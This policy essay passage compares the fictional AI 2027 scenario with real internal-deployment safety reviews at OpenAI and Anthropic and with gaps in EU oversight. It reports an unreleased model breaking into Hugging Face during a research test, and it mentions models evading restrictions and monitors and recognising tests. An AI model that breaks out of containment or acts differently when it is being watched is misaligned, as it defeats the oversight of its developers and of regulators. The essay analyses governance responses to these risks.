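A check at public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model responsible was never going to be released. Real rules have had a gap like the one OpenBrain exploits to escape British review, without anyone needing to be deceptive. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before deploying it, but the requirement also covered development only at the "Critical" level.

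By November 2026, OpenAI had described a stricter system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Employees using a model internally can give it access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code, which OpenAI treats as a major change in risk. Before a model gets this access, staff test whether it evades restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing.

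In the system 日本時事新聞 describes, outsiders test the most capable models at the last stage, before public release. The real company is still close to the fictional one in this respect, because its own staff check a model before colleagues use it and outsiders test it later. The safety case for training is also unfinished. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an aspiration.

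Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review before internal deployment, along with notes on unreleased models. It lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviews the risk assessment in the same report. The sceptic in *AI 2027* who objects to AIs writing safety cases would presumably object to this too. Claude's review may still catch mistakes, as long as people don't rely on Claude to vouch for itself. An outside check could help, and since April 2026 the trust that helps to govern Anthropic has been able to request external review of these reports.

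In November Anthropic added an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, has no such rule when it puts Agent-2 to work in January 2027. The wait wouldn't expose a model that can recognise a test, but it would give the safety team time before the model starts helping to build its successor.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause on general release the same day. That pause does less about this danger, because it keeps a model from the public but not from the company's own engineers. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Anthropic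 replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is a fair example, since it never reaches the public in either ending.

It is still legally unclear who may check such models, partly because the EU's AI Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. After the summer's incidents, the European Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the research exemption covers such testing. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the Act covers, but that doesn't settle which models the Act covers. The model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a research test, before anyone had deployed it. If the lawyers are right, European regulators would have had no authority to inspect it until its makers decided it was ready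 for use.
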